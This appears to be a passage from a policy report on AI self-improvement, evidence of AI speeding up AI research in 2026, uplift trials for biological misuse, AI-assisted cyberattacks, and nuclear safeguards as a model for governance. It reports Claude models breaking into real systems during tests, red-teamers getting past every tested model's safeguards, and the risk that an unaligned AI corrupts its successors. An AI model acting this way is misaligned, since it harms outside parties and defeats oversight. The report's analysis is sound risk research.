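so *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth accelerates if *λ* exceeds *β*, that is, if the extra AI labour more than makes up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. With *λ* at 0.5, a *β* of 0.3 gives the explosive case in the table and a *β* of 0.7 gives the slowing one. Nobody has measured either number for frontier AI research precisely enough to say which case applies.

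The equation also resolves part of the two-variable objection, because it includes something like fuel. The chips, *C*, determine the pace of growth, and the AI labour multiplies on them. Unlike neutrons, this labour can improve the conditions for its own growth, and it can use up the easiest ideas. The equation describes an explosion of efficiency rather than of intelligence, since *A* measures how much work the chips do, not how clever the best of that work is. Ord therefore considers it something of a lower bound.

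### The time each round takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. Someone has to design a change, test it and often train a new model before the improved system can start on the next change. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, the term physicists use for neutrons. His main result is that a fixed generation time rules out an asymptote.

An asymptote at some date requires capability to pass every finite level before that date. If each round takes a fixed time, only finitely many rounds fit in before then. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total is finite and there is no asymptote. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

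If the equation with *r* = 1.2 is applied once a year instead of continuously, *A* increases by 0.5 × *A*^1.2 each year. It goes from 1 to 1.5, then 2.3, 3.7 and 6.1, and reaches about 370 after ten years, where the continuous version had no finite value. Capability still grows faster every year, and 370 is more than twice what steady exponential growth would have produced.

A true asymptote, where capability grows without limit in a finite time, requires rounds of improvement to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into that time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If computer speed doubles every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers do the work that produces the doubling, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so the whole infinite series takes four years. Under this condition,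 even shrinking gains per round can add up to an explosion, provided that their sum has no limit.

Ord thinks real rounds of self-improvement are very unlikely to shrink like this. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a model good, and redesigning it would soon stop helping. Turning better training methods into a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. A training run like Grok 4's takes nearly five months on 100,000 chips, so a developer that needed a run of that size for every round would manage two or three rounds a year. Better methods could shorten the run, although developers have usually used such savings to train a more capable model.

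He expects several phases instead: growth at human speed, a period of acceleration as AI takes over the work and rounds get shorter, a faster but steady exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally a plateau. The absence of an asymptote is not very reassuring. A tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would produce a decade of progress each year. If monthly growth started at 10% and rose by 10 percentage points each month, capability would multiply about 310 times in a year without approaching an asymptote.

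Delayed neutrons gave Fermi minutes to react, and the slow parts of AI research similarly give AI developers time to react. Shortening those parts leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next. This matters most for loss of control because, as Ord notes, a single unaligned AI in the loop could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

### How much AI research AI did in 2026

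The most direct evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had made improvement about 1.8 times as fast.

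The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that METR was confident about that. Ord points out that progress can look linear on one natural measure and exponential on another, as with chess programs, so twice as many index points a year does not necessarily mean twice as much research.

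METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore cannot check this evidence, much of which also had several plausible readings.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence of the risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people answer such questions inaccurately. By November its view had changed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk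 of catastrophe from them was low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the change did not simply confirm what they already believed.

Counts of code are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, even instantaneous coding could only double their output. An eightfold increase means that the amount of other work isn't fixed, that AI speeds it up too, or that much of the new code is worth little. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the same figure that coding agents make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as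 productive, but some of his colleagues disagree. One person who commented on his analysis said they could test more product ideas with AI but found good ones about as often as before.

OpenAI's record of its models' prediction error provides evidence from a second company. This error, called pretraining loss (pretraining is the first stage of training), is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that tracking it is key to understanding progress in AI. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to typical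 probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Starting from 0.76, reaching that range would take about three years at the old pace and five or six months at the new one.

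The curve may exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which affects a loss measured per token, but it did so with GPT-4o, long before 2026. The loss also does not measure anything models learn after pretraining. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly.

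The published figures also cannot show how much of the faster fall was due to help from AI. Progress has accelerated before without automated researchers. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the time companies began training models to reason at length. It found no acceleration on the fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The shift to this kind of training began in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so it is unlikely to account for most of the doubling since October 2025.

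AI probably did speed up research at the leading companies considerably in 2026. That doesn't show that the process sustains itself, because replacing scarce human labour with plentiful AI labour would raise the pace for a while even if *r* were 0.8. A self-sustaining process would keep accelerating after AI already does most of the work, with the supply of chips held constant, and no company has yet run its research under those conditions. Forecasts of when AI will do nearly all the research still range widely. A simple model that Kwa published in February put 99% automation in about 2032, whereas an extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, which Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that near-full automation is plausible by the end of 2027.

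### Whether experiments will hold progress back

However many AI researchers there are, they still have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. If waiting for experiments takes up 30% of the time from idea to result, doing everything else instantly makes research only 3.3 times as fast. If extra labour adds nothing, *L*^*λ* in Ord's equation becomes a constant. The exponent on *A* then falls to 1 − *β*, which is below 1, so there is no explosion. OpenAI's spending fits this objection, since experiments took most of its research compute in 2024.

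However, better methods also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a tenfold gain in efficiency lets the same chips run ten times as many experiments, the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of researchers, and the exponent recovers. AI can also choose its experiments better and abandon unpromising ones early. This argument holds only if small experiments predict the results of large ones. The transformer's advantage over the older design was about sixfold in tiny training runs and grew with scale, so a team that tested it only on small models would have badly underestimated it. If many of the remaining ideas are like that, each serious test needs a large number of chips that efficiency gains cannot reduce.

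Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, which covers only one year, during which the companies are also adding chips. The finding is good evidence that the shortage of experiments has not stopped the acceleration so far, but weak evidence about what would happen if the number of chips stopped growing. Compute probably limits the rate of acceleration.

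### Who gains from self-improvement

These limits affect a small group far more than a large company. Suppose two developers start with equally good methods, but one has a thousand times as many chips. Chips enter the constant of the growth equation as *C*^*λ*, so with *λ* at 0.5 the smaller developer's constant is about 1/32 as large. When *r* is 1, the large developer's efficiency rises 148-fold in ten years, and the small one's rises by 17%. When *r* is 1.2, the large developer's curve reaches its asymptote in year 10, and the small one's in year 316. A group that has to make its own discoveries therefore gains almost nothing from self-improvement, even in the explosive case.

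The result changes if the large developer's methods leak. If they leak at once, the small developer's efficiency also rises 148-fold. It remains a thousand times weaker than its rival, but its 16 chips can now do the work that took about 2,400 at the start. That is more than the 2,000 chips that could train Kimi K2.5 in twelve weeks. This absolute gain may be enough for a terrorist, as opposed to a commercial rival.

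A delay before methods leak to rivals matters more as growth accelerates. A rival whose methods are one year old would trail the leader by a factor of 1.3 in the ninth year if *r* is 0.8, by 1.6 if *r* is 1, and by 32 if *r* is 1.2. Ord warns that self-improvement widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. That prospect could also frighten rival states into acting before the gap opens.

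The evidence from 2026 suggests that progress is concentrated at the frontier. The acceleration occurred at companies with some of the world's largest computing clusters, and no small group is known to have used self-improving AI to reach the frontier. Much of the acceleration is visible only in models the companies had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress has not changed, apart from one jump. He also quotes a rough estimate that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

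Methods and models continue to spread behind the frontier, though. Anthropic's redactions imply that the company expects knowledge of its methods to help competitors, at least those with enough chips to use it. In late 2026, open models were still only four to ten months behind the best released ones. But the same lag now gives the leaders a larger advantage in capability than it used to, because at twice the former pace, six months brings as much progress as a year did before.

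If progress keeps depending on large amounts of compute, governments can concentrate on a few companies and data centres. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to pretraining loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called for avoiding self-improvement without human oversight, but noted drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, including that it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits but prefer other measures, partly because developers could game a limit on loss. For example, a model that never learned to use the letter Z would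 predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. Ord's suggestion that developers report their generation times would be a useful addition, since a limit on loss is a poor guide to how much time people have to check each model.

All of these measures work only if the dangerous research takes place where regulators can find it. They would also leave much power and most of the risk of losing control inside a few companies, so outside inspectors would need to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted.

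If self-improvement mainly produces methods that need little compute and leak, limits on the leading developers would only delay each new capability. Governments would then have to rely more on protecting methods and weights from theft, persuading developers not to publish the most dangerous methods, and building defences that work against many attackers. Each improvement would also make chip controls less effective. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold every year, and that self-improvement doubles the pace, to tenfold every six months. The time until a group with 16 chips could train a model at Grok 4's level from scratch would drop from 4.7 years to about 2.3, if the methods reached the group without delay. A defence that takes three years to build would then arrive too late, although it would have been ready in time at the old pace.

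## Evidence that AI helps people do large-scale harm

A late defence is a serious problem only if the models that arrive first give attackers real help. Security agencies can watch criminals use AI to break into computer networks, but no AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known to have killed anyone, so researchers have to estimate the biological danger from tests and experiments.

### How researchers measure uplift

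The cheapest method is a knowledge test, which compares a model's answers with those of human specialists. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, describes a set of more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and another in chemistry. The specialists scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024, and the best have since scored up to 60% higher than them. Evaluators can repeat such a test on every new model. But the score measures only what the model knows, and a novice may ask the wrong questions, fail to notice a wrong answer or follow good advice badly. The test also doesn't measure how much the model adds to what the same novice could find with a search engine.

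In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, as an attacker would. They can find weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although the effort required for some kinds of request differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Red-teaming can show that a model can give a certain kind of help, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would get that help, because the specialists already know what a correct answer looks like.

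A controlled trial comes closest to measuring uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone, give everyone the same task, and compare the results. They often report a risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. The 95% confidence interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, and if it includes 1, AI may have made no difference. Trials are expensive and take months. They use harmless tasks and law-abiding volunteers, so applying their results to terrorists requires a further assumption.

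### From null results to large effects on paper

The first substantial trials found no significant benefit from using AI. In January 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research institute RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, for which 36 people planned imaginary attacks with or without a language model. The plans written with AI were not significantly more workable. The same month OpenAI reported a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. The model raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND's participants used public models, which often refused to help, while OpenAI gave the biologists a research version that refused less. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's.

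Later trials of written work found much larger effects. AISI asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory protocol, and found that AI multiplied their odds of producing a feasible one by 4.7 (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made success almost five times more likely, which is a common misreading of odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying that by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.2, or a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

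Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat specialists on three of the four sets that had specialist scores. This comparison may favor the novices, since the specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and some novices had experience testing language models. Almost 90% of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

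The models often did better alone than the novices using them. Some participants must have ignored good answers or failed to ask for them. A test of a model's knowledge can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with it, even on tasks done entirely on a computer.

AI also seems to help trained people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a trial with 33 participants. Biologists with doctorates scored 64% on a written plan with AI and 37% without it, though none of the plans was fully workable.

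### Trials in real laboratories

A lack of tacit knowledge should matter most in physical work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues gave ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience a harmless three-day procedure. Three of the five with AI completed it at the first attempt, against one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had completed the procedure. Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck. The researchers called the trial a pilot, and argued that because such studies will rarely be large enough for statistical significance, they should concentrate on where people get stuck.

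The largest trial so far supports that warning. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on harmless tasks that stood in for work a weapon maker might need to do. One group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. In that group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group that had only the internet.

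The risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. The interval is this wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Reliably detecting a doubled success rate would take roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

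Other measures in the same trial suggest a modest benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI raises success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On one of the easier tasks, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Active Site, which ran the trial, writes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that it has some confidence there was no large effect. That is reasonable if "large" means fivefold, but the main result alone does not rule out a doubling.

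A November 2026 reanalysis changed the explanation for this result. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. One task began with a planning step on the computer, and the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting it right. The reanalysis found that only 29 went on to use choices that could have worked, and that 12 of these completed the task. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. The models had given a lot of wrong advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

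The 29 were probably more careful than the rest, so 41% may be too high for novices in general. Still, the reanalysis weakens the reassuring reading of the trial, that hands-on skill was the main obstacle and would remain so however good models became. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether better advice would have raised the final success rate. Transformer quotes AISI as saying that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, but AISI has not published the figures. There also seems to be no public trial of how much AI helps trained biologists in a real laboratory. Chemistry has had even less attention, although Aum Shinrikyo killed people with a chemical weapon and failed with biological ones.

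### Whether current models already raise the risk

In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that developers' safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge and inadequate benchmarks. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemistry to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding biological task, judged the answers accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person to a weapon. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) similarly argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

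Brent and McKelvey's evidence shows that a model can describe the steps, but no novice carried them out, and there was no comparison group. The Norwegian bomber succeeded in 2011, before any such model existed, so his case shows only what a determined person can do without AI. It is also a single success, and a fair sample would include people who tried and failed. The trial by Hong and colleagues used newer models than Brent and McKelvey did and still found no clear increase in completed work. Brent and McKelvey's conclusion about the models of 2024 goes further than the evidence.

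They have a stronger case on motivation. The volunteers in Hong's trial had 156 hours and could not study at home, whereas a terrorist might persist for years. But the volunteers also had free use of a fully stocked laboratory, and a terrorist would have to acquire the equipment and materials without attracting attention. Harmless trials can therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk.

According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked five cases of worrying biological research with its Claude models. The cases are not evidence of completed harm, but the users were scientists, and the laboratory trials have tested only novices.

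### From a capability to expected deaths

Even a precise measure of uplift would not tell a government how many people are likely to die. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, tries to bridge that gap for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. He supposes that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus of a certain complexity and also helps attackers draw up satisfactory plans. He then estimates six quantities:

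- the number of people with a given level of training;
- the share of them who could make the virus;
- the chance that someone would catch or stop them;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

He did this separately for about 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates, 20 million science graduates and 200 million other people. Six specialists and five "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of prediction) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The table shows the central figures, with 90% ranges in brackets.

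| Estimate | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it (Righetti) | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (Righetti) | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (reviewers) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year (Righetti) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year (reviewers) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

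By Righetti's estimate, AI raises the number of capable people elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and he thinks they are less likely to try. He estimates that 0.3 per million laboratory biologists would try each year, compared with 0.03 per million science graduates, or 0.06 with AI. He expects about one in five attacks to grow into an epidemic, with a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths.

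An expected toll of 14,000 deaths a year reflects about a 1% annual chance of an epidemic that might kill millions, with no deaths in most years. The central figures are medians from a simulation with very lopsided results. If those results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, as quantities produced by multiplication often do, the average would be about 58,000 deaths a year. A government weighing expected lives against the cost of a safeguard should use the average.

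Righetti's central estimates and those of his reviewers differed by less than a factor of two. Much of their disagreement was about the worst case, where he allowed for a yearly chance of 13% and the typical reviewer allowed for 3.3%. All the ranges are very wide. For example, the typical reviewer's upper figure for deaths with AI is about 450 times the lower one. The ranges in the table are medians of the reviewers' answers, so they don't show how much individual reviewers differed. The reviewers had Righetti's analysis when they made their estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be.

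Trials of AI mainly help estimate one of the six quantities, the share of people who could make the virus. In Hong's trial, of which Righetti was a senior author, that share was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with an interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. If the trial's tasks fairly represent the work of making the virus, the models of mid-2025 had probably not reached Righetti's ten-point threshold. No trial can measure how many people would try, and past attacks are too rare to provide a reliable estimate. That estimate has to rely on expert judgement, but the panel that predicted the results of Hong's trial overestimated both the success rate and the effect of AI.

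### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

Evidence on cyberattacks is far more direct, because victims report attacks and investigators can examine the tools. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about programs in which an AI model carries out an intrusion step by step. Developers originally built these programs so that security teams could test their own organisation's defences.

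*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found these programs work faster than human attackers without them, search more thoroughly, learn at once from failed attempts and cost little to run. However, they exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave attackers nothing a typical criminal could not already have obtained. The agency judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The programs are also noisy and so easy to detect, though later versions may be stealthier. One was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission.

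The attackers used cheap, capable open-weight models or bought access to closed models from illegal resellers. An earlier NCSC assessment predicted that open models would probably make it easier for attackers to build such tools. Through resellers, criminals can use a model even when its weights are secret, though the developer can at least look for the accounts involved and close them.

The NCSC reported a rise in attacks but gave no figure, so nobody can calculate from its statement how many attacks AI caused. Some of the rise may reflect greater attention, since organisations that have heard of a tool are more likely to recognise and report it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), published on 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC's announcement, reported that experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the surge in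 newly discovered flaws. The two reports could both be true if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses that nobody had repaired. That would also fit the NCSC's forecast in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

The judgement that the attacks were not novel may soon be out of date. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaws. If open models are still four to seven months behind in this skill, as AISI estimated in the summer, criminals could be using comparable models by the spring or summer of 2027.

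### Break-ins without a malicious user

AI systems have also attacked outsiders when nobody wanted them to. Kramarz (2026), in *One breach, please, and make no mistakes*, notes that agents built inside AI laboratories have attacked public infrastructure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that models from Meta and Google had also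 entered real companies' systems during tests. These cases are very different from a system seizing power, because human error made the break-ins possible and the models were doing a version of what the testers had asked. But screening customers would not have prevented the harm, because the users were the developers' own testers.

### Observed harm, measured help and inferred catastrophe

Only the claim about cyberattacks rests on observed harm, and so far that harm is mostly of a familiar kind, done faster and more cheaply. For biology, researchers have measured large gains in written work and small, uncertain gains in the laboratory, all with models that are now out of date. The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is an inference from those measurements and from guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how an epidemic would spread. It can justify precautions, because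 direct evidence would come only from an actual epidemic, but it can't support a confident estimate of the risk.

Nuclear weapons differ because AI helps most with expertise, while the main obstacle to building a bomb is getting the material. If someone adapted Righetti's calculation to nuclear terrorism, the share of people able to build a bomb would depend almost entirely on who could get highly enriched uranium or plutonium. An AI adviser that turned a million people into competent bomb designers would barely change that share, because none of them would have the material. A government with its own enrichment plant could gain more, since AI might help its engineers run the plant better.

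## Uranium and computer chips as points of control

Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce because both are hard to make. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily enough for a bomb. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. The isotopes are almost identical chemically, so an enrichment plant must separate them by a mass difference of little more than 1%, usually by spinning a uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and extracting it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel takes another specialised plant.

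These fissile materials are an unusually good control point because every bomb needs one of them and few states can make them. They also leave traces, and Afina and Lewis (2023) note in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the London institute Chatham House, that routine inspections can detect the tiniest amounts. Enrichment also takes time, which gives other states some warning. A state's "breakout time" is the minimum time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb.

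### From a declaration to an inspection

IAEA safeguards start with a declaration in which a state that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons tells the agency how much nuclear material it has and which facilities hold it. The declaration leaves out only mines, ore mills and some waste sites. Operators then keep accounts of the material in each area of a facility. The IAEA likens its work on these accounts to a bank audit. Inspectors compare the facility's books with the state's reports, then check that the material is there.

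The books for any period should balance:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for.

The result is rarely exactly zero, because nobody can measure powders and liquids perfectly. The error matters at a large plant such as Japan's Rokkasho, which is designed to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. An error of 1% there would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's estimate.

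Besides checking the books, inspectors therefore seal containers and install cameras to show whether anyone has opened or moved something between visits. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. In 2021 its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals, and safeguards covered more than 1,300 sites, according to the IAEA's bulletin. Continuity is hard to restore once it is lost. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* gives the example of North Korea, which expelled the inspectors in 2009. Since then outsiders have had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data.

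During a visit, inspectors count and weigh items, measure their radiation, take samples for the laboratory and compare the building with its declared design. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that because inspectors cannot measure everything precisely, they make quick checks of many containers, which would reveal a large loss from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample, which would reveal small losses from many. If a little material is missing from 50 of 1,000 containers, each container has a 95% chance of being intact, so a sample of *n* containers misses the loss with a probability of roughly 0.95^*n*. Measuring 45 containers gives a 90% chance of finding the loss, measuring 59 gives 95%, and measuring 90 gives 99%. The IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

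It also needs to define how large a loss matters and how quickly inspectors should find it. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The timeliness goal is the target time for detecting the sudden removal of one significant quantity. It depends on how long a state that had already prepared everything else would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. The IAEA applies the goals below where it has not yet concluded that a state has no undeclared material.

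| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Separated highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
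| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For material that is already metal, the one-month goal is at least three times as long as the estimated time to make the components. Baker also reports that some critics think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half of the official quantities. The figures are best understood as targets for planning inspections, and they cannot guarantee a warning in time.

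When the agency finds a discrepancy, it asks the state to explain, measures again or requests wider access. If it cannot verify the state's declaration, it can report the state to the UN Security Council without proving that anyone diverted material. All its verification work cost about $150 million in 2022, or 0.3% of what OpenAI has committed to spending on computing for 2026.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

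These procedures check what a state has declared, and in Iraq they revealed little else. In the 1980s, Iraq built a large secret nuclear weapons programme without IAEA inspectors noticing, even though part of it was in buildings next to ones they were visiting. Other governments learned how far the programme had gone only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. Baker writes that Iraq nearly made nuclear weapons, which may be an overstatement, since it had enriched very little uranium by then.

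The gap was partly deliberate. Experts have suggested, usually with little evidence, that the negotiators of the early 1970s expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants and doubted that most states could build a complete fuel cycle. Baker accepts this explanation. The negotiators also thought that governments would not let inspectors go wherever they liked.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform known as Programme 93+2. Some changes, such as taking environmental samples, needed no new legal authority. For those that did, the agency adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. The protocol is voluntary, but states that accept it must declare more, including factories that make centrifuges and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some restrictions, take samples anywhere else in the country. Using such powers,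 inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran.

According to Baker, states besides Iraq, including Iran, Libya and Syria, built secret facilities under the older agreements without the IAEA noticing. Afina and Lewis are therefore too generous when they call the safeguards extraordinarily successful except in Iraq. The stronger system under the Additional Protocol has had few tests, since no state is known to have tried to build a secret fuel plant while the protocol applied to it. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared material. It depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. Even so, no state has acquired a nuclear weapon while it was a non-nuclear member of the treaty, as North Korea announced its withdrawal before acquiring one.

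### How chips compare

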